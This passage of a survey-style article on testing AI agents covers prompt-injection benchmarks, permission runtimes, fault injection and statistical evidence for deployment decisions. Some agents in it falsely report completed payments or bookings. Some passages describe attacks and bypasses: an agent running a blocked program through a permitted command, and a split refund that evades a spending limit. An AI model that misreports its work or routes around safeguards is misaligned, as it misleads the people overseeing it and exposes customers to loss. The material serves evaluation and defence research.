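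In the approval tests, a second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed permission requests in place of a person. The results again depended on the harness. With Codex CLI, 81.7% of attacks succeeded despite the review. With Qwen Code, none did, but only half of the work checks passed. Claude Code showed the clearest improvement, as attack success fell from 100% to 43.3% and utility rose slightly. A human reviewer might be more careful than this model, or might start approving everything after many requests.

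Protections can also block one route to an operation and leave another open. In one run with a list of permitted commands, the harness blocked an unauthorized program, and the agent then ran the same program through a permitted command. All the work checks and damage checks were positive. In another run, the agent finished the same task without the program, so the task did not require it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues advise harness developers to test every route to a protected operation.

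Only GLM-5.2 was tested, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other models. A protection has less to prevent when a model already ignores the misleading documents. But the method would work with any model, and a company can apply it to its own tasks before deciding which restrictions are worth their drawbacks.

### Whether an attack changes the task

An attack test can give a misleading result if the attack also changes what the user asked for. Shahriyar and colleagues give the example of an invoice that the agent should pay to company A. If an attacker adds a note telling the agent to pay company B, the correct payee is still A, so paying B is a failure. If the tester replaces A with B in the trusted record itself, paying B is correct. If the tester instead disables the usual payment method, the agent can still pay A through an approved backup.

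They propose "executable task contracts", which are programs that check each modified task before the agent runs. The modified task is a valid test only if it meets four conditions:

- It is well formed, with no required field missing.
- The change is one that the test's rules allow.
- The facts that define the task, such as the payee and the amount, are the same as before.
- At least one approved way to complete the original task still works.

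To see how much this matters, they stored 14,336 runs by four small models on 64 office tasks and scored the same runs under different rules. One common rule accepts a change if the new text's embedding is close to the old one's. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar embeddings. The rule usually accepted swapping one payee for another, which alters the task but barely changes the text. It often rejected valid attacks that added a hostile sentence, because this changes the text more. Across four embedding models, the rule accepted 75% to 100% of the changes that altered the task and rejected 24% to 45% of the valid attacks.

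Under one version of the similarity rule, Mistral-7B appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks. Also requiring the contract reduced the count to 26, because on the other 38 tasks every attack counted as a success had changed the task itself. Requiring the contract alone gave 48 tasks, because the similarity rule had also excluded valid attacks that worked. For two of the other models, the count stayed at 64 under all three rules, so the error doesn't always affect the result.

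AgentDojo has a similar problem in its Slack environment, where one of the places a tester can insert text is also a channel name. Editing it changes which channel the user's request refers to. A contract catches this only if someone has listed the channel name as a protected fact. Listing such facts is feasible for a payment, but much harder for an open-ended request such as "tidy up my project".

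### Unfinished runs

Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks and crashes during 40 of them, and 12 of the other 60 succeed. Counting the crashes as safe gives an attack success rate of 12%, which can make an unreliable agent look safer than a reliable one. Excluding the crashes gives 20%. If all 40 interrupted attacks would have succeeded without the crashes, the rate would be 52%.

In HarnessSafe, Zhang, Wang and colleagues exclude invalid and unfinished runs from the score instead of counting them as safe. They report these runs separately, along with the coverage, the share of the benchmark's 328 cases that count towards the score. They compare harnesses only on the cases that every harness in the comparison could run. OpenCode and Kimi Code could not run the cases in which an attack passes from an agent's memory into a reusable skill, and the researchers treat this as missing evidence.

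Dropping runs is only a partial solution. HarnessRisk also excludes runs that failed because of an outage or a crash, and Bai and colleagues warn that the excluded runs are unlikely to be a random sample. If long and difficult cases crash more often, the remaining cases are easier than the full set. Reporting the coverage at least shows readers how large this bias could be.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also record how far each attack got, on a scale from no contact with the tampered material, through a blocked attempt at a violation, to a completed violation. Attacks on OpenCode with Qwen 3.7 Plus and on Hermes with Kimi K3 succeeded at nearly the same rate, 10.08% and 10.81%. But failed attacks on Hermes more often reached an attempted violation, while those on OpenCode more often ended soon after the agent had read the tampered material. Hermes therefore depended more on violations being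 blocked after the agent attempted them, which is useful to know before loosening its permissions.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent safety in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They found that 24 report only safety, so an agent that does nothing could score well on them. Twelve report safety and utility separately, as AgentDojo does.

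They also tested whether benchmarks agree, by running 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to meet a target. To measure agreement, they used Kendall's coefficient of concordance. For $m$ benchmarks that each rank $n$ models without ties, it is

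$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where $S$ is found by adding up each model's ranks and summing the squared differences between these totals and their average. $W$ is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and random rankings average $1/m$, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. The result was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so there was no sign of agreement.

Some disagreement is expected, since a model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still follow a hidden instruction. The two injection benchmarks should agree more, but InjecAgent could hardly rank the models because 10 of the 12 had an attack success rate of zero. On AgentDojo, by contrast, the review reports a rate of 100% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

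Those AgentDojo figures look doubtful. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which uses a different set of indirect attacks, reports rates of 9.5% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the harness. Li, Fung and colleagues calculated the AgentDojo rate as one minus a "security" score. If that score counted successful attacks instead of blocked ones, every rate in the column would be inverted. The three models would have a rate of zero, and Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, would go from safest to least safe on AgentDojo. The researchers defend the figures by noting that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's environments, but an inverted scale would produce the same pattern. This explanation is a conjecture, but until someone checks it, the value of 0.10 is poor evidence that safety benchmarks contradict each other. The count of benchmarks that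 ignore utility is unaffected.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks lets people compare agents, and a company can repeat it after changing the model or a permission. But an attacker who fails will try something else, and developers can tune a defence to attacks they have already seen. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 attack studies and 11 benchmarks and found that few tested defences against attackers who adapt.

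An attack's success rate can depend heavily on its goal. *On Task, Off Track* also tested attacks whose goal was close to the user's own task but wrong. On AgentDojo, the success rate of a single attempt ranged from 3.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 16.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With three attempts, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol reached 32.4%, compared with 2.3% for the fixed goals. Nearly every model scored close to zero on the fixed goals, so those scores gave no useful ranking.

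*AutoDojo* generates new attacks instead of reusing old ones. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the PIGuard defence stopped all of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks but let through 8.2% of the generated ones, and 13.2% in the banking environment. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the generated attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, compared with 13.9% when the request was fully specified. Test builders who make vague product requests precise may therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

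Persistence helps an attacker as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attack attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in a public competition. Spread evenly over the competition's 37 harmful behaviours, that is about 324 attempts each. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance, attackers would be expected to trigger roughly 80% of the behaviours, but they triggered 13 of the 37, or 35%. Some behaviours were evidently much harder to trigger than others, so the average rate overstated the danger for most of them and understated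 it for a few. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 8.5% of attempts succeeded, attackers triggered all 37.

Adaptive tests are harder to compare because the result depends on the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts as well as on the agent. Two companies that each report a 5% attack success rate may have hired very different attackers. Testing every agent with the same attacker, time limit and number of attempts removes part of this problem. Reporting how many goals the attacker reached at least once, alongside the success rate per attempt, shows whether the attacker found a reliable way in despite a low average rate.

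EvoRiskBench combines the two approaches. An automated system revises its attacks until they work, and the researchers then freeze the cases so that every agent faces the same ones. This probably produces stronger attacks than writing a list in advance. However, the attacks are tailored to the agent used to develop them, so they may be less effective against other agents, whose weaknesses the system did not search for.

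## Failure suites and permission tests

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it, for example if a tool times out, a machine restarts halfway through an order, or a routine email includes a colleague's salary. Failure suites test for this, often by deliberately causing technical faults (fault injection).

### A payment whose reply is lost

Suppose a person at the lamp shop has approved Ana Ruiz's $140 refund. The agent sends the request to the payment provider and the provider pays Ana, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, which it would also see if the request had never reached the provider. Ana may get $280 if the agent sends a new request, or no refund at all if it does nothing.

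A careful agent searches the provider's records for a payment with this refund's reference number. Some providers also accept an idempotency key, a unique label for a request. If the same key arrives twice, the provider returns the first result and doesn't pay again. An agent that can neither search the records nor retry with the same key should tell a person that the outcome is unknown.

To turn this into a test, the tester has to specify the effects in advance.

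| | Refund test |
|---|---|
| Allowed effects | One $140 payment to Ana; any number of look-ups; a repeat of the request with the same key; a note to a person that the outcome is unknown |
| Forbidden effects | A second payment; a request with a new key before the agent knows what happened to the first; a message to Ana that the refund failed or succeeded, without evidence |
| Records the verifier needs | The provider's ledger; every request with its time and key; the time at which the tester cut the connection; the approval; the agent's messages; the final state of the ticket |

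The payment provider's ledger is the most important record to check, because an agent that issues a refund twice may still write "refunded" in the shop's database only once. A verifier that compares only that database with the correct version, as in τ-bench, would not detect the second payment.

The test also needs a second version in which the request never reaches the provider. An agent that always sends a new request passes this version but pays twice in the original, while one that assumes the payment went through passes the original but never makes the payment here. Only an agent that finds out what happened, or asks for help, passes both.

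*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds this caution into a runtime, the software layer that carries out an agent's actions. The runtime records each outside call before making it and checks that record after a crash. If it can establish that the call never started, it cancels the plan. If the call may have started, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the call. Only evidence from the provider, such as a receipt, can resolve an unknown outcome. Zhang tested the runtime in six crash cases, using a separate ledger to count the calls. Passing required never sending the same call twice, and the runtime passed all six. A provider that misbehaves could still pay twice, which Zhang doesn't claim to prevent.

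The simplest system in *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) had no such record. It added an amount to a database entry, crashed after saving it, and added the amount again when it restarted. Huang, Ru and colleagues fixed this by using a single transaction to save the change and a note that the step was complete, so the database keeps both or neither. A shop can't do the same for a refund, because the payment provider's ledger is outside its database.

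### Injected tool faults

*ReliabilityBench* injects faults into roughly 15–20% of an agent's tool calls, including timeouts, rate limits and changed data formats. Its experiments compared two agent designs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The other, Reflexion, also reviews its failures before trying again. Both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a now outdated model. The faults lowered ReAct's pass rate by 7.5% and Reflexion's by 10%. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. That difference could easily be due to chance.

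The suite can't test for a double payment. When it simulates a timeout, it returns an error without running the tool, so trying again is always safe. An agent that learned to retry everything would do well on the suite but could pay Ana twice in real use.

The two designs also encountered different numbers of faults, because the suite injects them at random. An agent that makes more calls tends to encounter more. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every recovery method the same tasks and the same schedule of faults.

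Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, tested 14 models on a suite of 300 tasks, which cover office services, images and video, and professional consultations. The suite can inject tool errors, and it measures robustness as

$$s_{\text{robustness}} = \frac{|T_{\text{recovered}}|}{|T_{\text{errored}}|},$$

where $T_{\text{errored}}$ is the set of tool types that returned at least one injected error, and $T_{\text{recovered}}$ contains those from which the agent later got a successful response. If no tool fails, the score is 1. The main results used an error rate of zero, so every model got full marks for robustness in them.

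When the researchers turned the errors on in a separate analysis, the share of tasks that a model passed at least once in three attempts stayed about the same, but the share it passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. The errors therefore seldom made a task impossible for a model, but they made its success much less reliable.

The formula would count a second successful payment to Ana as a recovery. Claw-Eval guards against this by multiplying the whole score by a safety score that drops to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action. But someone has to write the rule that forbids the action, and only 86 of the 300 tasks have such rules.

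Claw-Eval's verifier uses the agent's trace, logs from the services it called, and a snapshot of the final environment. An ordinary language model judge missed 44% of the safety violations and 13% of the robustness failures that this verifier caught.

### Denied permissions and false denials

To test permissions, Zhang wrote 33 tasks for Agent libOS, each with a list of allowed and forbidden effects. The tasks cover actions such as changing files, running commands, starting child processes and connecting to remote services. A fixed script chooses every action, so the suite tests the runtime rather than a model's judgement.

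Zhang ran the same scripts on three deliberately simple systems. One passes tool calls straight through, one adds a confirmation step, and one allows or blocks whole categories of tools. Zhang also removed individual protections from the full runtime, a method called ablation.

| System | Unauthorized effects | False denials | Tasks that passed the safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 | 100% |
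| Direct tool calls | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 | 39.4% |
| Confirmation step | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 | 39.4% |
| Tool categories | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 | 39.4% |
| Runtime without approval checks | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 | 100% |
| Runtime without separation of stored data | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 | 93.9% |
| Runtime without limits on copied processes | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 | 97.0% |

In the column for unauthorized effects, the second number counts only effects that took place, so the 119 doesn't include forbidden actions that the runtime blocked. The three simple systems each let through 20 forbidden effects. The rate is 69% for direct tool calls and 31% for the confirmation step only because the system with the confirmation step also carried out more allowed actions.

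False denials are allowed actions that the system blocked. Testers have to count them because a runtime that refuses everything would pass a test that counted only unauthorized effects. The category system blocked 15 of 24 allowed actions and still let through 20 forbidden ones. False denials can also weaken security over time if frustrated users give the agent broader permissions.

The ablations show which protections the suite tests. Removing the separation of stored data let two forbidden effects through, and removing the limits on copied processes let one through. Removing the approval checks let none through, although one task failed. Either other protections stopped the same actions, or the suite included no forbidden action that only the approval checks would have stopped.

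Zhang warns against generalizing from these numbers. The simple systems lack parts on purpose, so their results don't measure the security of commercial products that work in a similar way. The zeros describe only the tested tasks and don't estimate risk in open use. Zhang designed both the runtime and the tasks. In 12 further runs with a real language model, the runtime passed every safety check and the agent completed every task, but all 12 used the same model configuration.

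In those runs, Zhang counted a forbidden call as a safety success if the runtime blocked it, even if the agent had ignored an instruction by making the call. This is the right way to score a runtime. A company choosing a model would also want to know how often the model made such calls, and whether it then stopped, asked for permission or tried something else.

### Which actions a control checks

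Agent libOS can refuse only actions that pass through it, and Zhang acknowledges that other code on the same computer can act without going through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) measured this kind of gap for several other controls. They identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compared eight setups. One has no controls, and the others place them in a gateway in front of the tools, inside the harness, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. By their analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every setup except the one in the kernel.

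To check the analysis, the researchers replayed 15 fixed actions without a language model. These actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with each control's own log. They classed an action as "checked" if the control evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without evaluation, and "prevented" if something outside the control's policy, such as a network block, stopped it.

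Permission checks in the harness and a gateway in front of the tools evaluated all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, evaluated seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Going by these counts, adding ActPlane to the other controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination.

A checked action can still be harmful, because a badly written policy can allow it. The study measures only whether the control checked the action.

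Before each run, guardscope attempts an action that the policy must deny, and it starts the test only after the control has blocked it. Other permission tests would benefit from the same precaution. Without it, a control that hasn't finished loading looks like one the agent has bypassed.

### Disclosure in ordinary tasks

Permission checks help less when an agent is allowed to read sensitive information but shares it with the wrong person. In 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea studied this in 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes a task in which an agent arranges a meeting with a partner company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting mention that the agent's company may sue the partner. The agent has to remind its colleagues of this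 without telling the partner.

Each institute designed six tasks and built its own test system, and both institutes ran all 12 tasks. Three unnamed models attempted each task ten times on each system, for a total of 720 runs. Every task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety, and a fourth model used the logs to judge whether each run met them. The table shows the percentage of runs that met all the criteria.

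| Tasks designed by | Test system | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Singapore | Korea | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Korea | Singapore | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| Korea | Korea | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

Most failed runs missed only a few criteria. Across the table, the models met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria. But one email to the wrong person can be a serious leak, so the stricter measure is more useful here. In one task, a customer with a delayed laptop order pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices. In all ten runs on Singapore's system, Models A and C met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety criterion.

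Model B did best in every row, but on the Singapore tasks it scored only 35.0% on the Korean system, compared with 58.3% on the other system. It met all the safety criteria in at least 98% of those runs on both systems, so the gap came almost entirely from lower correctness. The two institutes shared tasks and criteria but still got noticeably different scores for the same model.

If an agent never reached the risky step, for instance because it sent no email, the institutes marked the safety criterion "not applicable", left it out of the safety score and reported how often this happened. The share was highest, at 19.1%, for Model C on the Korean tasks and system, where it also met the fewest correctness criteria. It can be hard for a judge to tell whether an agent acted safely or never reached the risky step. One agent was supposed to summarize software issues without revealing secrets,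 but it read only the titles. The judge model praised the agent for protecting the data, while a human reviewer said the run hadn't tested this.

Some agents also reported work they hadn't done. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked the payment button and reported seeing a payment confirmation, although the page still showed the payment form. It then added two flights to the user's calendar and said the booking was finished. In the lost-reply test, such an agent might tell Ana that her money had arrived, which is another reason for the verifier to read the provider's ledger.

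The simulated user can also cause errors. In another attempt at the flight task, the agent reported that it couldn't find the reservation. The model playing the user then made up a confirmation number and flight times, and the agent continued using the false details.

### Who chooses the faults

A fault injection test can overstate a system's reliability if its designers inject only the faults they built the system to handle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own test. They built three small systems, one to update business records, one to share files between agents and one to publish maps. They ran each through 12 scenarios, most of which contained a fault. The systems handled 2, 2 and 1 of their 12 scenarios correctly with no special controls, and 11 each with all the controls on.

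The researchers acknowledge that they chose the faults because their controls should handle them. The one scenario that each full system failed was a deliberate exception, in which the information the system relied on was wrong. A score of 11 out of 12 therefore shows that the controls work as designed, but it doesn't predict how well they would handle the faults that occur in an ordinary month. The study's 2,160 runs don't make the score more predictive, because all ten variants of each scenario gave the same result within each configuration.

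In the map system, adding retries without checking the finished map raised the number of scenarios with a false report of success from 8 to 10. The system got past a temporary publishing error, then reported success although the published map was blank or broken. This finding is harder to attribute to favourable selection because the added control made the results worse.

Testers can reduce the bias by having someone outside the development team choose the faults, or by fixing the list before the team builds the controls. To test crashes, they can interrupt the agent after each step in turn, so nobody has to guess which steps are dangerous.

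Incident logs are another source of faults that the designers did not pick. A shop could recreate the conditions that led to each duplicate refund, stuck order and misdirected email from the past year. But real incidents don't remove the bias if the developers have already used them to design the controls. Huang and colleagues based their scenarios partly on failures that companies had described, and those same accounts shaped the controls. A fairer test would use incidents that happened after the controls were finished or that the developers had never seen.

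Huang and colleagues recommend keeping a public set of old failures, a hidden set controlled by an outside reviewer, and a queue of new incidents still to be assessed. Once developers use a hidden case to make a repair, that case can show only whether the old fault has returned, so the reviewer has to replace it.

There is still little evidence that this works for agents. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) describes a system that stores each failure of a deployed agent with the conditions that produced it, and runs the case again after a repair. Meng piloted the system on a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution, but used 81 prepared questions instead of real incidents and injected no tool faults. The pilot also doesn't show that the method reduced failures.

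Incident logs have their own selection problem, because they contain only the failures that somebody noticed. Customers will probably complain about a missing refund but may not report a duplicate one. If an agent includes a salary in an email, the recipient may not realize it was a mistake. A shop can find some of these cases by comparing its refund records with the payment provider's ledger, or by having someone read a random sample of the agent's emails.

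## Which evidence supports which decision

Suppose the lamp shop has public benchmark scores for several models, results on its own refund tasks, and logs from some attack and failure tests. Each result comes from one model with a particular harness, set of permissions and test environment. In *The Illusion of Evaluation* (November 2026), Palia and colleagues argue that a result holds only for the configuration that produced it. To apply it to another configuration, the shop has to explain what has changed and why the changes shouldn't affect the result.

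Some test results carry over to a new model or harness more easily than others. If a test shows that the payment software blocks unapproved refunds above $100, that should remain true when the shop switches models, because the software applies the limit to every request. A test in which the agent ignored instructions hidden in an email is weak evidence about a new model. The result may not even hold for the same model with another harness, as the HarnessRisk results for GLM-5.2 showed.

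Palia and colleagues name six challenges for anyone who evaluates a product:

- Identify the product's own risks. General lists of AI risks can miss harms that come from a product's tools and permissions. A security agent may accurately summarize the scans it ran without having scanned the most important machines.
- Design a test that measures the risk. A judge that rewards a completed refund without checking who controls the account doesn't measure fraud.
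- Interpret the number. Tests designed to find failures don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use.
- Verify the outcome. An agent's claim that it issued a refund doesn't prove that the money moved.
- Justify the transfer. A product can inherit a model's weakness without failing at the same rate, because its controls may block some of the harm and its tools may add new ways to cause it.
- Decide how much evidence is enough. This depends on the decision, and no single passing score works for all of them.

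They propose a written record that links one version of a product, and one claim about it, to one decision. Reviewers state whether the evidence supports the claim, partially supports it, doesn't support it, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. They also name the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty. The lamp shop's record might end like this:

Version 3 of the refund agent made no wrong payments on 119 requests drawn at random from March. This partially supports the claim that it handles ordinary refunds correctly, but does not show how it responds to fraud. The shop will let the agent pay up to $50 without approval, compare every payment with the provider's ledger, and review this decision when the model changes.

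*The Illusion of Evaluation* is a position paper that draws on its authors' experience and earlier research. Its twelve example products are illustrations, not observed incidents. Palia and colleagues did not test whether the record improves decisions, and they warn that companies could fill it in as a formality. Their point about transfer has better support, because other researchers have found that model rankings changed when they swapped harnesses.

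### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

A single verified failure can justify a repair. If one email can make the agent pay a stranger $5,000, the shop should fix the fault at once. It doesn't need to know how often such emails arrive, because an attacker who finds the fault can exploit it repeatedly. With a minor fault that nobody can exploit, such as a confusing confirmation message, the shop may reasonably want to know how often it occurs before paying for a repair.

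Tests chosen to reveal failures give a poor estimate of how often an agent fails. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing a subset of benchmark tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents failed 53.0% of the tasks that a language model rated hardest, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. Anyone who treated the hard subset as typical would estimate a success rate of 47% instead of about 73%. A method that chose tasks from across categories gave better estimates. With 100 of the 500 tasks, it came within 0.8 points of one agent's full score and cut the cost from $225 to $47. A shop that wants both to find faults and to estimate their frequency should therefore choose a separate set of tasks for each purpose.

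When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If each trial fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $N$ trials is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

For 119 trials, the bound is about 2.5%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same method to calculate how many trials are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is below 5%. It takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

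The 2.5% bound does not apply to the Agent libOS runtime's result of zero forbidden effects out of 119. The 119 effects came from only 33 tasks, which Zhang wrote by hand, so they were neither random nor independent. Running the same scripts ten times would produce 1,190 effects but almost no new information. The same limitation applies to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which tests how command-line agents enforce limits and describes its tested mechanisms as "a selection, not a sample".

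The lamp shop could get a valid bound on the agent's rate of wrong payments by drawing 119 of last month's refund requests at random and running each one once. If the agent made no wrong payments, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence that the agent would pay wrongly on at most 2.5% of similar requests. This bound wouldn't cover attackers, because they choose what they send.

A small failure rate can matter when there are many requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. At 10,000 refund requests a month, a failure rate of 2.5% would mean 250 wrong payments. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or ten wrong payments a month, the shop would need about 3,000 random requests without a failure.

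Comparing two rare failure rates is harder still. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures. That result puts each model's failure rate below about 0.15%, but one model could fail ten times as often as the other.

How low the bound has to be depends on the stakes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) starts from the loss ratio $L$, the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is justified only if, after the tests, the odds that the system is unsafe are at most $1/L$. Suppose $L$ is 100 and the odds were even beforehand. If an unsafe system would fail 1% of the tests, the tester needs 915 tests without a failure. If it would fail 0.1%, the number is 9,204, and at 0.01% it is 92,097. (The figures appear to assume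 that a safe system fails half as often as an unsafe one. If a safe system never failed, 459 tests would be enough in the 1% case.)

### Four decisions about a refund agent

The lamp shop has to decide which models to try, which configuration to choose, whether it has fixed a permission fault, and whether to release the agent.

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
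| Shortlist models | Public scores on the same version of a test under matched conditions | A high score with a harness the shop can't use |
| Choose a configuration | Runs of every candidate on the same private refund tasks | A public ranking of models |
| Fix a permission fault | Repeats and variations of the failed case, checked in the ledger | A higher average success rate |
| Release the product | Fresh tasks, attacks and faults on the exact product, plus a random sample of requests | The score that won the comparison |

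Mistakes on a shortlist do little harm as long as the shop keeps several models. It shouldn't drop one for trailing by a few points, because its own harness may reverse the order. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely rankings of the same models agree between two harnesses. Their estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 depending on the benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also project that choosing the right mix of benchmarks, tasks and harnesses could cut the cost of a reliable ranking by up to 83%.

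When the shop chooses a configuration, it needs to know how well the model and harness work together. It might run each of three models with each of two harnesses on the same 200 refund tasks, with the same order records and budget. It should also run the same attacks on every combination, since the one that completes the most refunds may be the easiest to trick.

The winning version's score will probably be too high. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, compared scores on development tests with scores on hidden cases for 21 tasks. Picking the attempt with the best development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points compared with picking at random, about half of the largest possible gain. But development scores were on average 17.6 points higher than hidden ones. Development tests can therefore help the shop choose a version but overstate how well it will work.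 The shop should set some tasks aside and use them only once, to test the winner.

Suppose that in one attack test, a customer's email asks the agent to send a $140 refund as two payments of $70. The payment software checks each payment against the $100 limit and allows both. The provider's ledger shows that $140 went out without approval. This one case is enough to justify a repair, so the shop changes the software to add up all refunds on an order.

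To test the repair, the shop repeats the original attack and then tries three smaller payments, or two payments a day apart. It also checks that the software still allows two legitimate refunds on separate orders. A script can send these requests straight to the payment software, so the tests take little effort to run and don't depend on whether the model acts on the email. They can show that this limit now works, but they can't rule out other faults in the agent.

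Releasing the agent requires the most evidence, because its errors would affect customers. The shop needs to test the exact version it plans to release on the tasks it set aside, a random sample of real requests, attacks, and lost payment replies. Good results on ordinary tasks can't replace the attack tests, as *AGIBenchmark* warns about its own scores.

If the shop uses a language model to judge the agent's messages, it should first compare that judge with people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide a release. The exact cut-offs are debatable, but stricter checks make sense when the decision has larger consequences. In a survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation, he found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Errors in the judge also combine with other errors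 in the test. In Caban's illustration, which he presents as a rough conceptual bound, a test that loses 30% of its validity through poor tasks, 20% through an unrealistic simulated customer and 25% through its judge keeps only 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75).

Limits on the agent can make up for some missing evidence. Suppose the shop starts with 500 requests a month and lets the agent pay at most $50 per request without approval. If the 2.5% bound applies, the expected loss is at most about $625 a month. Even if the agent got every payment wrong, the loss would be at most $25,000 a month. That maximum holds without a random sample, but only if the software enforces the $50 limit, which is why the split-payment test matters.

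### What an average can hide

A single score for all this evidence can favour an agent that the shop should not release. In this invented comparison, each figure is the percentage of tests passed.

| Test | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Public customer-service tasks | 96 | 80 |
| Private refund tasks | 94 | 78 |
| Tool faults | 90 | 78 |
| Attempts at unauthorized refunds | 60 | 100 |
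| Average | 85 | 84 |

Configuration A has the higher average although it allowed 40% of the unauthorized refunds. Pooling the tests would give those refunds even less weight. If there were 300 public tasks, 200 private tasks, 50 fault tests and 20 attempts at unauthorized refunds, A would lead about 94% to 80%. An agent that allowed all 20 unauthorized refunds would lose only 3.5 percentage points.

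Converting everything to dollars would be a more defensible way to get one number. The shop would multiply the cost of each kind of failure by how often it happens and add up the results. But attack tests don't measure how often attacks will happen, so the shop would have to guess one of the most important numbers.

A better rule is to require every configuration to pass the boundary tests before comparing how much work it completes. The shop should check any failure against the ledger before disqualifying an agent, in case the verifier is faulty. The shop also needs to set a minimum success rate, to rule out an agent that does nothing. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) likewise calls for benchmarks to report diagnostic results and not just an average.

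### Which tests to pay for first

The case for starting with open, shared tests is that outsiders can check them and many organizations can split the cost. Kapoor and colleagues shared all the logs from their $40,000 experiment, so a small organization can study the results for free. Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026) wrote *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* for Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They argue that existing tasks and tools let test builders spend their effort on expert knowledge and validation.

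Independent checks of benchmark scores are still rare. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of Hugging Face's agent evaluation guide, reports a study in which 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one source. To make checking easier, Hugging Face's Community Evals system links scores to reproducible test specifications and shows the history of submissions (InfoQ, 2026). Small organizations don't need their own hardware to run these checks. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) tested six open models on a large engineering benchmark using only Hugging Face's servers.

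An open test can keep some of its questions secret. Ghosh and colleagues suggest protecting the questions but publishing the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the task design. In a pilot that 박정환 also describes, Google DeepMind used a secure computing environment that hid the test questions from the model's owner and the model's weights from the tester. Neither approach makes public tasks more relevant to the lamp shop, because none of those tasks include its refund rules.

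People who favor starting with private product tests can reply that the shop is buying an agent for its own customers. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about unusual cases, and that writing tests forces them to resolve the disagreement. It also says that teams with their own tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

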